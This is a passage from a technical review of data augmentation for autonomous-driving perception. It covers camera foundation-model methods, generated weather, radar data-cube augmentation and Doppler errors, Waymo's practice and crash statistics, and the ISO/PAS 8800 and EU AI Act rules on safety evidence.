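*VFM4SDG* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests the contribution of DINOv3 more directly. It starts from Co-DETR, a detector with a smaller pretrained image network, and compares augmentation against guidance from DINOv3. The augmentation method NP randomly changes the statistics of the network's early features.

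| Training of Co-DETR | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Foggy day | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.4 | 40.8 | 18.3 | 43.4 | 38.2 |
| OA-DG | 47.9 | 40.7 | 17.8 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| *PhysAug* | 48.7 | 41.1 | 21.6 | 44.4 | 39.0 |
| NP | 51.2 | 47.7 | 23.1 | 44.6 | 41.7 |
| Guidance from DINOv3 | 56.1 | 50.7 | 29.0 | 47.4 | 45.8 |

OA-DG lowered every score, and *PhysAug* lowered the score on clear nights. *PhysAug* had added 8.9 points to Faster R-CNN's score, but only 1.7 to RF-DETR's and 0.7 to Co-DETR's. NP, the best augmentation here, raised scores less than half as much as DINOv3 did.

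The DINOv3 method has two parts. The first, used only during training, teaches the detector to reproduce the similarities that DINOv3 computes between parts of an image. The second also feeds DINOv3's features into the detector at test time, so the large model has to run in the vehicle. The first part alone raised the average to 40.0, less than NP achieved, so most of the method's advantage over augmentation depends on extra computation at test time.

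The highest scores come from using a pretrained model as the main image network. In *GIFT* (2026), a detector built on DINOv2-Large averaged 54.1 in unseen conditions with DINOv2 frozen. *GIFT* then adjusts DINOv2 slightly in a way designed to preserve the relations between its features, training less than 1 percent as many parameters as DINOv2 contains. This raised the average to 59.4, with 63.3 on clear nights and 49.9 on rainy nights. With a Faster R-CNN detection head on DINOv2, *GIFT* scored 57.0, compared with 27.9 for ordinary Faster R-CNN.

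These gains are several times larger than those from augmentation, but *GIFT* processed only about five images per second, which is slow for a vehicle with several cameras. DINOv2's training images also almost certainly include streets at night and in rain, so these conditions weren't entirely new to the detector, even though it had no labelled examples of them. As with CLIP, the benefit probably comes from more varied real images, which colour changes and noise can't provide.

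### Weather painted by image-editing models

Generative models can add effects that ordinary augmentation can't, such as reflections on a wet road or headlights at dusk. Many of them are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. A written instruction guides the process towards a condition such as heavy rain. Developers also give the model information from the original photograph to keep the street itself unchanged.

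*AtteConDA* (Noguchi, 2026) uses three maps to generate a new image. They show the class of every pixel, its relative distance, and the edges of objects. The maps can conflict, for example around distant trees, so the software selects the most useful one for each small patch. If the new image keeps every object in place, the old labels still apply.

That condition often fails. Noguchi shows a vehicle that disappears or turns into something else during repainting. On 3,048 Waymo images, the method scored 0.107 for preserving objects, where 1 is perfect, and an earlier method, DGInStyle, scored 0.079. An object detector produced this score, so some apparent losses may be objects that it failed to recognise in the new weather. Even so, developers need to check the labels before reusing them. Noguchi did not test whether training on the images improves a network, but cites earlier reports that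 DGInStyle improved segmentation and SynDiff-AD improved both segmentation and driving.

*CLAP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) makes the clearest recent claim for driving. It adapts a planner to 42 difficult stretches of road, such as construction zones, without changing the planner's network. For each stretch, the software learns a short series of numbers that the planner receives along with its camera images. Only 5 to 20 hard frames per stretch were available, so Zhu and colleagues used Qwen-Image-Edit, a general image-editing model, to make rainy and dusk versions of the training frames. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over four seconds.

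| Planner | Hard frames, original | Hard frames, rain or dusk | Normal frames, original | Normal frames, rain or dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adaptation | 2.125 | 2.284 | 1.007 | 1.154 |
| Adapted | 1.426 | 1.877 | 0.934 | 1.178 |
| Adapted with generated weather | 1.408 | 1.291 | 0.928 | 1.072 |

With generated weather in training, the planner's error on hard frames in rain or dusk fell by 31 percent, from 1.877 to 1.291. But Qwen-Image-Edit generated the weather in both the training and the test images. Although Zhu and colleagues kept the training and test frames separate, the planner was trained on the same editor's rain and dusk on the same stretches of road. It may have adapted to that editor's typical colours and textures, so the result is closer to an in-distribution test than to evidence about real rain.

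The planner's results on hard frames support this suspicion. After training with generated weather, it did better on repainted hard frames than on the originals (1.291 compared with 1.408), although real rain should make a construction zone harder to drive through. Normal frames did not show this pattern. The editor may have simplified the scenes, or the planner may have adapted especially well to edited images.

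As with simulated snow, the recorded path stays the same after repainting, so the planner doesn't learn to slow down in rain. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs to be validated in real conditions. Real recordings of the same roads in rain and at dusk would be the most direct test. A simpler first check would be to repaint the test frames with a different editor and see how much of the 31 percent remains.

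## Radar: what can be perturbed, and what has been tested

Darkness, fog and snow disturb radar less than they disturb cameras and lidar, so developers have less need to prepare a radar network for bad weather. Changing the radar hardware is a greater problem. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that antennas, signals and the manufacturer's processing differ between radars. A network trained on one radar may learn patterns produced by that radar's processing instead of patterns that apply to other radars. Labelled radar data are also scarce, and most work on radar augmentation aims to make up for this shortage.

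### From echoes to a point cloud

Most automotive radars send chirps, short signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is sending at a higher frequency, and the difference gives the distance. If the target is moving towards or away from the sensor, the echo's phase (its position within the wave cycle) changes from one chirp to the next, which gives the Doppler velocity. Phase differences between the antennas give the direction.

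Fourier transforms turn these samples into a data cube with four axes: range, Doppler velocity, azimuth (the horizontal angle) and elevation (the vertical angle). Each cell stores a magnitude and a phase. In Huang and colleagues' single-chip radar recordings, a cube has 256 range cells, 64 Doppler cells, 8 azimuth cells and 2 elevation cells. In the recordings made from a bicycle, a range cell covered 8.7 centimetres and a Doppler cell 0.25 metres per second. Such radars measure direction much more coarsely, with a resolution of about 15 degrees. At a distance of 20 metres, that is roughly 5 metres, more than the length of most cars.

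To extract a point cloud, the software usually looks for cells that stand out from their surroundings, a method known as constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection. In the version that Brodeski, Bilik and Giryes (2019), in *Deep Radar Detector*, describe, it averages the energy Z of M surrounding cells,

y = (1/M) Σₖ Zₖ,

and skips the immediate neighbours, because a strong echo spills over into them. The cell becomes a point if its energy exceeds y by a set margin. Brodeski and colleagues used 16 decibels, a factor of 40. The result depends on the settings. With one choice of window, 96.6 percent of the detections lay within one cell of the true range and velocity, and with a larger window 98.7 percent did.

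CFAR also discards weak echoes that a network could use. When Huang and colleagues set all rejected cells to zero, the test loss rose by 31.5 percent, more than when they removed nine tenths of the training data. Leaving out the Doppler transform raised the loss by 22.5 percent. Networks evidently rely heavily on Doppler velocity, so an augmentation that falsifies it could substantially harm their performance.

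### How lidar operations falsify Doppler velocity

A radar measures only the part of a target's motion that lies along the line of sight. For a target at (x, y) that moves at (vₓ, v_y) relative to the sensor, the Doppler velocity is

v_r = (x vₓ + y v_y) / √(x² + y²).

Suppose a target straight ahead recedes at 10 metres per second. If the software moves it to 45 degrees off axis without changing its speed or direction of travel, the radar should measure 10 × cos 45° = 7.1 metres per second, but the copied point keeps the original value of 10. The table applies the same formula to other operations, with velocities in metres per second.

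| Operation | Example | Stored value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one target | From straight ahead to 45° off axis, receding at 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Turning one car by 90° on the spot | Straight ahead, receding at 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Shifting the whole scan 3.3 m sideways | 10 m ahead, crossing at 10 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Rotating the whole scan about the sensor | Straight ahead, receding at 10 | 10 | 10 |
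| Flipping the whole scan left to right | Straight ahead, receding at 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Scaling the whole scan about the sensor | Straight ahead, receding at 10 | 10 | 10 |

Rotation about the sensor is harmless because the target's position and motion turn together. Scaling does not change a target's direction from the sensor, but shifting does, especially for nearby objects. Leng and colleagues got their best lidar results on the Waymo data with a typical shift of 3.3 metres. Using that setting for radar would give most nearby traffic the wrong velocity.

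Even rotation changes a moving vehicle's apparent direction of travel. If the vehicle drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second, a road sign directly ahead approaches at that speed. After a 45-degree rotation, the sign lies off to one side but still approaches at 10 metres per second, as if the vehicle were sliding diagonally across the road. The data remain consistent, but a network that estimates the vehicle's own motion needs its label rotated too.

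In *4D-RaDiff*, Kwok, Caesar and Palffy (2025) repeat a warning from the makers of View-of-Delft, a Dutch radar dataset, that simple augmentations may distort Doppler values, but they train all their detectors with flips, rotations of up to 45 degrees and scaling by up to 5 percent. These three operations leave the Doppler values correct when applied to the whole scan. The warning does matter for shifts and for changes to single objects.

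Ground-truth sampling keeps a pasted object in its original direction, but the vehicle may have been driving at a different speed when it recorded the object than when it recorded the new scan. If a vehicle passes a parked car at 15 m/s, its radar measures the car approaching at up to 15 m/s. If those points are pasted into a scan recorded at 5 m/s, the parked car appears to be driving towards the vehicle at 10 m/s. This error does not occur if the vehicle's own motion has already been subtracted from the Doppler values.

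Developers can correct these errors by recalculating v_r for the new position. This requires the object's full velocity, which radar does not measure. Labels that track the object over several scans can supply it. Wu and colleagues mention one detector, HyperDet, whose augmentation moves objects while keeping Doppler velocity consistent. A simpler option is to move the object around the sensor and turn it by the same angle, as some lidar methods do.

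### Changing the data cube

Augmentation can also be applied to the radar data cube, before CFAR thresholding discards any of it. Huang and colleagues used six augmentation operations on the cube. They trained one version of their network to predict occupied space and another to estimate the sensor's own velocity.

| Operation | Change to the cube | Change to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude scaling | Multiplies all magnitudes by a random factor, typically 0.8 to 1.2 | None |
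| Phase offset | Adds a random angle to the phase | None |
| Azimuth flip | Swaps left and right in half of the samples | Occupied space mirrored; sideways velocity reversed |
| Doppler flip | Swaps approaching and receding in half of the samples | Sensor velocity reversed |
| Range scaling | Multiplies distances by 1 to 2 and crops the rest | Occupied space scaled to match |
| Velocity scaling | Multiplies Doppler velocities by a random factor, typically 0.8 to 1.2 | Sensor velocity scaled to match |

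They did not flip the elevation axis, because the ground is always below the sensor.

The phase offset probably contributes little. Training on magnitudes alone changed the loss by only 0.04 percent, so the network hardly uses the phase that remains after the Fourier transforms. A Doppler flip reverses the measured direction of motion. This does no harm when the task is to find occupied space, but it would mislead a detector that uses Doppler velocity to tell the front of a car from its rear, because half the cars would appear to be driving backwards.

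Velocity scaling has to account for the radar's limited velocity range. The radar on the bicycle could measure velocities between −8 and 8 m/s. Anything faster wraps around, so a target moving at 9 m/s is recorded as −7 m/s. When the software scales velocities up, it wraps them in the same way, and when it scales them down, it fills the empty cells with zeros.

Range scaling comes closest to imitating a different radar setting. The network receives distances in range cells rather than metres, and each cell covered 4.4 centimetres in the indoor recordings and 8.7 outdoors. Doubling the distances in an outdoor cube therefore makes its effective cell size about the same as in an indoor cube. Cell size would count as what Gao and colleagues call a spurious feature that varies between domains, so range scaling could be a targeted augmentation for new radar settings. But it doesn't adjust echo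 strength to match the new distances, and an object's echo is only about a sixteenth as strong at twice the distance.

Other researchers have perturbed the signal even earlier or imitated physical effects:

- Brodeski and colleagues had only calibration recordings of a single metal reflector, at fixed distances and velocities. Multiplying the raw samples by exp(jπ a(t)), where a(t) is a chosen phase shift, moved the reflector to any range and Doppler velocity.
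- Radar MIMO Mask, which Wu and colleagues describe, switches off some of the antennas and randomly disturbs the phase of the others. This imitates an incomplete set of antennas, and so perhaps also a cheaper radar.
- Sheeny (2020), in *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing*, varied attenuation, range and speckle (the grainy pattern that overlapping echoes produce) to recognise objects in a controlled setting.

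### What augmentation was worth in a million samples

Huang and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of what radar augmentation achieves. Their million samples cover 29 hours of recordings from in and around Pittsburgh, split roughly equally between walks inside buildings, walks outdoors and bicycle rides. For testing, they set aside about 4.5 hours of recordings from three buildings, part of a neighbourhood and rides in certain directions. The bicycle routes overlap slightly near the campus where every ride began.

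Test loss was 5.87 percent higher without augmentation than with all six operations, and 3.89 percent higher with only the first four in the table. The four simple operations therefore reduced the loss by about 2 points, not much more than the margin of error of 1.2 to 1.3 points on each figure. Range and velocity scaling accounted for most of the improvement.

The earlier estimate that augmentation was worth roughly 1.8 times the data comes from a short calculation. Ten times as much data cut the loss by about 20 percent, so n times as much multiplies it by 0.8 to the power log₁₀ n. To offset the 5.87 percent,

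log₁₀ n = ln 1.0587 / ln 1.25 = 0.0570 / 0.2231 = 0.256,

which gives n = 1.8, or between 1.6 and 2.0 if one allows for the margin of error. On the same scale, the four simple operations were worth a factor of 1.2, and range and velocity scaling a further 1.5.

Recordings from other settings also helped, but less than the same amount of extra data from the same setting would be expected to. In each of the three settings, a network trained on that setting alone had a loss 2.8 to 5.8 percent higher than one trained on all three. Adding the other two settings roughly tripled the training data. By the rule above, tripling it with samples from the same setting would have made a difference of about 11 percent.

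The result applies to new buildings and streets in one city, with one type of radar in daylight and fair weather. The bicycle averaged 5.4 metres per second (about 19 kilometres per hour), and the range ended at 22 metres because the lidar that supplied the labels reached no farther. Automotive radars have to detect cars at ten times that distance, where echoes are weaker, and at motorway speeds, where velocities wrap around more often. The test loss measures errors in occupied space, and nobody knows how many missed cars or pedestrians a 6 percent difference would mean.

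### Pasting objects by way of lidar

In a data cube, an object's echo spreads over many cells and mixes with echoes from its surroundings, so developers cannot cut it out as cleanly as a group of lidar points. Jung, Paek and Kong (2025), in *L2RDaS*, paste the object into a lidar scan and then convert the scan to radar:

1. They train a generator network on clear-weather scenes from K-Radar to turn a lidar scan into the radar data from the same moment.
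2. They paste labelled objects into other lidar scans from the training set.
3. They add artificial points along the edges of each labelled box and around its centre. Without them, objects in the generated radar data came out blurred or slightly displaced.
4. The generator converts the scan, including the reflections around the new objects.
5. They train a detector on the real and the generated data together.

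The same generator can convert lidar datasets that contain no such radar data. Jung and colleagues applied it to KITTI, nuScenes, View-of-Delft and Dual Radar, and added the converted data to the K-Radar training set. The table gives the AP for cars on K-Radar, first for boxes seen from above and then for 3D boxes.

| Detector | K-Radar only | With pasted objects | With four converted datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
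| RTNH | 50.3 / 42.8 | 53.1 / 45.8 | 53.6 / 45.9 |
| RadarPillarNet | 43.8 / 39.7 | 46.5 / 43.6 | 46.4 / 43.8 |
| RPFA-Net | 37.9 / 35.7 | 43.6 / 40.9 | 44.8 / 37.1 |
| Average gain | – | 3.75 / 4.03 | 4.25 / 2.87 |

All three detectors improved, but the pasted objects may not be the reason. Jung and colleagues did not train a detector on real data plus generated copies without pasted objects, so the gains could have come from the larger training set. The converted datasets, which contain no pasted objects, brought gains of similar size.

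The paper presents the method as a way to generalise across driving scenarios, but every test used K-Radar, whose training and test parts contain the same kinds of weather. The experiment shows that converted street scenes from other countries help a detector on Korean roads, but not how a detector trained in Korea would perform elsewhere. The test was also lenient, since a box needed an overlap of only 0.3 to count as correct.

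The generated data contain no Doppler velocity, because a single lidar scan does not show motion. Pasting therefore cannot make velocities inconsistent, but a detector cannot learn to use velocity from these data either. RTNH scored 43.1 in bird's-eye view when trained only on generated K-Radar data, compared with 50.3 when trained on real data.

### Generated point clouds

*4D-RaDiff* produces radar points with their Doppler velocity and echo strength. A diffusion model takes the position, size, heading, velocity and class of a labelled box and fills the box with points. A second model generates the background from a lidar scan.

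Kwok and colleagues first used the generated objects for ground-truth sampling on View-of-Delft, with the detector CenterPoint. Most of the gain came from pasting real objects, which raised AP from 65.2 to 74.1 for cyclists and from 34.9 to 43.2 for pedestrians. Pedestrian AP was 42.3 with generated pedestrians instead of real ones, and 44.4 with both. Generated pedestrians were therefore nearly as useful as real ones, but combining the two added only about a point to the result with real ones alone.

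They then tested three detectors on TruckScenes, a larger dataset recorded mainly on German motorways by a lorry with six radars. Adding generated objects to real ones raised the average AP by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and AP for cars by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Bicycles, which make up 0.16 percent of the labels, gained the most, with CenterPoint's AP for them rising from 0 to 4.8. But Kwok and colleagues pasted more objects from the rare classes, and pasting the few real bicycles more often might have had a similar effect.

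Whole generated scans are much less realistic than single generated objects. CenterPoint scored an average AP of 46.0 on View-of-Delft after training on real scans, and at most 13.6 after training only on generated ones. It scored up to 48.9 after pre-training on generated scans and then training on all the real ones.

The pre-trained detector still reached 47.6 with only a tenth of the real scans, but this doesn't establish that generated data can replace most of the labels. Kwok and colleagues took every tenth scan from recordings made at ten scans per second, so the remaining scans still show nearly every street and car in the full set. They also give no score for a detector trained on that tenth without pre-training, so the contribution of the generated scans is unknown.

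*RadarGen* (Borreda, Ding and colleagues, 2025) generates radar points from camera images, so a developer can edit a photograph, such as by replacing a car with a lorry, and obtain matching radar data. To measure realism, Borreda and colleagues took a detector trained on real radar data and ran it on the generated scans. It scored 0.48 on real scans and 0.30 on generated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines AP with errors in quantities such as size and velocity. They did not train a detector on the generated data, so its value as augmentation remains untested. The method also depends on what the cameras can see, and they excluded very dark scenes, although darkness is one of the conditions in which radar is most needed.

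### New weather, cities and radars

Hardly anyone has tested whether radar augmentation helps in a new domain. Wu and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026, and their review describes no experiment in which researchers trained the same network with and without an augmentation and compared the two on another radar, in another city or in unfamiliar weather. They may have missed some, because augmentation is not their main subject. They call for tests across radars, vehicles and cities as future work.

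Data for testing radar augmentation in bad weather already exist. Sheeny recorded radar data in fog, rain and snow, but developed the augmentation in a separate, controlled experiment. K-Radar labels the weather in each scene, so researchers could train a detector on its clear scenes, with and without augmentation, and test both versions in snow. Snow should degrade radar less than lidar, though Wu and colleagues note that rain and snow do affect radar.

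The best evidence so far on new places comes from the separate buildings and streets in Pittsburgh. Huang and colleagues also tested their network on Coloradar, an older dataset with different range and Doppler settings, and it did better on average than earlier methods. But they first trained it further on Coloradar data, so the result shows how well the network adapts with new training data. They also did not repeat the test without augmentation, so the result does not show how much augmentation helped.

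The closest thing to a test on new hardware is a 2019 experiment in which Brodeski and colleagues trained a network on recordings from 158 individual radars and tested it on 78 others. The network's azimuth was correct to within two cells in 97.5 percent of cases, compared with at most 89.7 percent for conventional processing. The conventional method was at a disadvantage because it had to use an average calibration instead of one made for each unit. The only target was a metal reflector in a chamber built to absorb stray echoes. The experiment shows that a network can work despite differences between individual radars, but it doesn't show how much the phase shifts contributed, because no network was trained without augmentation for comparison.

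Dual Radar would allow a stricter test because it records the same drives with two different 4D radars. A detector trained on one radar could be run on the other, with the streets, traffic and weather unchanged. The test could cover flips, point drop and pasted objects. Testing range scaling or antenna masking would require raw data from both radars, and many road datasets release only processed point clouds.

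## Vehicles in service and safety standards

Driverless taxis drive on streets, in weather and with sensors that are missing from research datasets. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published many articles about how it trains and tests its vehicles, but they contain very little about augmentation. Its crash statistics don't show how much augmentation helps in these conditions either.

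### How Waymo prepares for new conditions

One article, Waymo (2020), does measure the effect of augmentation. It reports that the company began applying RandAugment to camera images in 2019 and saw significant improvements in several networks, including some that recognise construction equipment and animals, but it gives no figures for these. For lidar, it reports that the automated search by Cheng and colleagues reduced the number of labelled examples a detector needed to as little as a tenth.

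The factor of ten is the most favourable figure, and the factor for cars, described earlier, was only about 3. These tests and the main tests of LidarAugment by Leng and colleagues also used held-out scenes from Waymo's own dataset rather than scenes from an unfamiliar city.

Waymo emphasises real recordings for bad weather. Waymo (2021) used mobile weather stations to study how different kinds of fog affect its sensors, and collected data in bad weather for both training and testing. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes tens of thousands of miles driven in snowy conditions in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The company also practises in simulation and on closed courses, where vehicles lose traction on ice. In March, it released videos of its vehicles in wintry conditions in Denver, Detroit, New York and other cities, according to Westword.

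Waymo may also add noise or simulated snow to clear recordings, but does not mention doing so. A system learns more from real snow than it could from perturbed scans. Waymo's software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from bare road, and the vehicle slows when it detects less grip.

A new generation of sensors also changes the domain. Waymo (2024) introduced a setup with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, and Waymo (2026) reports that the number of cameras is less than half that of the previous generation. The company says its models also learn from data recorded with older hardware, and that this drastically reduces the miles needed to train and validate a new generation.

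This is a claim about transfer between sensors, but Waymo does not report how well a network trained only on the old sensors works with the new ones. The new sensors had already recorded thousands of miles on real roads by then, so the process is closer to adaptation than to generalisation. Waymo is equally careful with new vehicles, and in July 2026 it was still driving its Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars with a specialist on board to validate the system (Waymo, 2026).

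### Generated scenes in training and testing

The closest thing to augmentation in Waymo's recent articles is generated sensor data. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that generates camera and lidar data for a recorded scene after engineers change its weather or time of day with written instructions. Waymo (2026) went further with a model based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of interactive 3D environments. Waymo's model can simulate light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene with lidar data.

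Waymo has not shown how much this helps. The Decoder points out that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

Waymo uses its simulator for both training and testing, which raises the same concern as the planner that was trained and tested on rain from one image editor. The overlap is wider at Waymo because the driving software, the simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving all derive from one large model. If that model misrepresents how heavy snow looks, all three could share the error. Tests on real roads and closed courses reduce this risk.

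Other companies are also looking for more varied data. Transport Topics reports that the British company Wayve has announced its own model for generating synthetic data and that Nvidia and Uber plan to collect millions of hours of robotaxi driving.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of sensor, using detailed maps, training fewer and larger models, and retraining on data from the fleet. None of the lessons concerns data augmentation. This is only weak evidence about whether augmentation is useful, since flips and rotations may be too routine to make such a list. But Waymo does state that nothing can replace miles driven without a human at the wheel.

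### What the crash statistics measure

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results for single cities are in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

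| Analysis | Crashes counted | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Causing injury | 82% |
| Waymo | Causing serious injury or worse | 95% |
| Waymo | Causing injury and involving pedestrians | 93% |
| Insurance institute | Overall | 68% |
| Insurance institute | Phoenix | 76% |
| Insurance institute | Los Angeles | 71% |
| Insurance institute | San Francisco | 35% |

The low figure for San Francisco is more likely to come from differences in traffic, or in how safely people drive in each city, than from a failure to generalise. The city is one of Waymo's oldest testing grounds, and by 2021 the company had been driving there for more than a decade.

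These statistics compare Waymo's vehicles with human drivers. Measuring the effect of an augmentation would require comparing two groups of Waymo vehicles that differed only in that augmentation, but Waymo (2023) describes software updates that improve the entire fleet, which leaves no comparison group.

Even with two such groups, the test would take a very long time. Suppose an augmentation prevented 10 percent of crashes, and vehicles without it had 1.28 crashes per million miles. After each group had driven 570 million miles, the group without the augmentation would have had about 730 crashes and the group with it about 657. The difference of 73 is about twice the standard error, √(730 + 657) ≈ 37, which is barely enough to distinguish it from chance. Together, the two groups would have driven more than four times the distance in Waymo's analysis.

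Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the accumulated miles. In February 2026, when the new sensors entered driverless use, the total was just under 200 million miles. More than a quarter of the miles analysed were therefore driven after that change, and the overall figure covers at least two sensor setups.

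A crash rate also depends on more than perception. Separate software checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws before the vehicle follows it, and remote staff can help when a vehicle has trouble. Radar may still detect a pedestrian whom the lidar network misses. Waymo also decides when to operate based on local conditions. If it suspends service in the worst snow, the crash rate does not reflect how the perception network would have performed in that snow.

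### The freeway ban

Serious failures are just as hard to attribute to augmentation. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo vehicle tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

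Similar incidents in May had already led to a nationwide pause. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its vehicles continued to enter construction zones. Sataua does not say what the corrections were or whether they included retraining the perception network.

The incident could have happened because the network missed the cones, the vehicle relied too much on a map that showed an open lane, or the planner misjudged where the closure began. More varied training images might help the network detect cones but would not correct the planner. Waymo's earlier success with construction equipment does not show which fault occurred, because a vehicle can recognise an excavator and still drive into the closed lane beside it.

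The usual augmentations are also poorly suited to this problem, because flipping or jittering an ordinary freeway scene does not create a closure. Developers need recordings of real closures or simulated scenes in which cones and barriers change where the vehicle may drive.

### What the ISO standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives the car industry guidance on AI in safety-related functions. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that fall short even though nothing is broken, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian in fog. Developers use augmentation to reduce this second kind of failure.

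Under ISO/PAS 8800, each developer has to construct an assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the risk from a particular AI system is acceptably low. ISO explains that the uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. A developer who relies on augmentation would therefore have to show that it works for the system in question. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

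In a draft from August 2024, ISO placed "Augmentation of data" under "Training safety measures", alongside transfer learning and the tuning of training settings. The section is in an informative annex, which contains advice rather than requirements. A separate chapter covers testing of the finished system and includes a section on virtual and physical tests. The draft therefore treats augmentation mainly as a training method, though its placement does not rule out using augmented data in tests.

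### Whether augmented data can count as test evidence

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, explain how developers can apply ISO/PAS 8800 to datasets. All of them work at the chip company Qualcomm. Of the properties that the standard lists for a safe dataset, two matter most for augmentation:

- Completeness means that the data cover the conditions in which the system will operate, safety-critical situations and plausible perturbations of the data. A dataset without night scenes is incomplete if the vehicle will drive at night.
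- Independence means that no information leaks between datasets, for example from training data to test data. Putting neighbouring video frames into both sets violates it, and so does recording both only on the same streets in the same weather.

Perturbed data can help make a dataset complete, but a noisy copy of a training scan is not an independent test, because the network was trained on the same street and cars. If the object database used for ground-truth sampling includes cars from test scans, pasting them into training scans leaks test data into training.

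Leakage between training and test data can inflate results considerably. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of networks that draw road maps from sensor data. It found that nuScenes and Argoverse 2 often include the same places in both training and test data, and that the networks performed significantly worse when the two were separated by location.

Abbaspour and colleagues' own example requirements do not always deal clearly with augmented data. One requires at least 2,200 frames in the "real world test dataset", which would exclude generated scenes. Another requires at least 10,000 fully labelled images for training and validation, but the check only counts images and labels. A developer with 1,000 photographs could pass by making ten altered copies of each, without adding any new streets. A stricter requirement would count separate locations or drives as well as images.

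They do allow synthetic scenes as test evidence. In their case study, a camera network may mistake shadows for obstacles or miss pedestrians in harsh light and shadow. They propose generating such scenes with a simulator or a generative model and adding them to the test data as "objective evidence" that the system meets its safety requirements. This is their own proposal, not a rule they quote from ISO.

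Such scenes can reveal a weakness, and they are cheaper and safer to produce than real ones. But as with generated rain, passing a test on them is weaker evidence than a good score on real recordings kept out of training.

ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for a traceable link in both directions between each AI safety requirement and the matching data requirements, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). If a vehicle must detect pedestrians in fog, for example, the developer has to specify what foggy data is needed. Simulated fog could supply some of the specified training data, but real fog recorded in a separate place would be a much stronger test.

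*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already translated the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components. The paper argues that they have not done so for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some conditions but may ask a human to take over. Without those error rates, developers cannot tell whether an augmentation that adds 2 points of AP makes a vehicle safe enough.

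### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust. It does not apply directly to cars, because Article 2 leaves motor vehicles largely to the EU's vehicle approval laws. But the Act amends those laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles.
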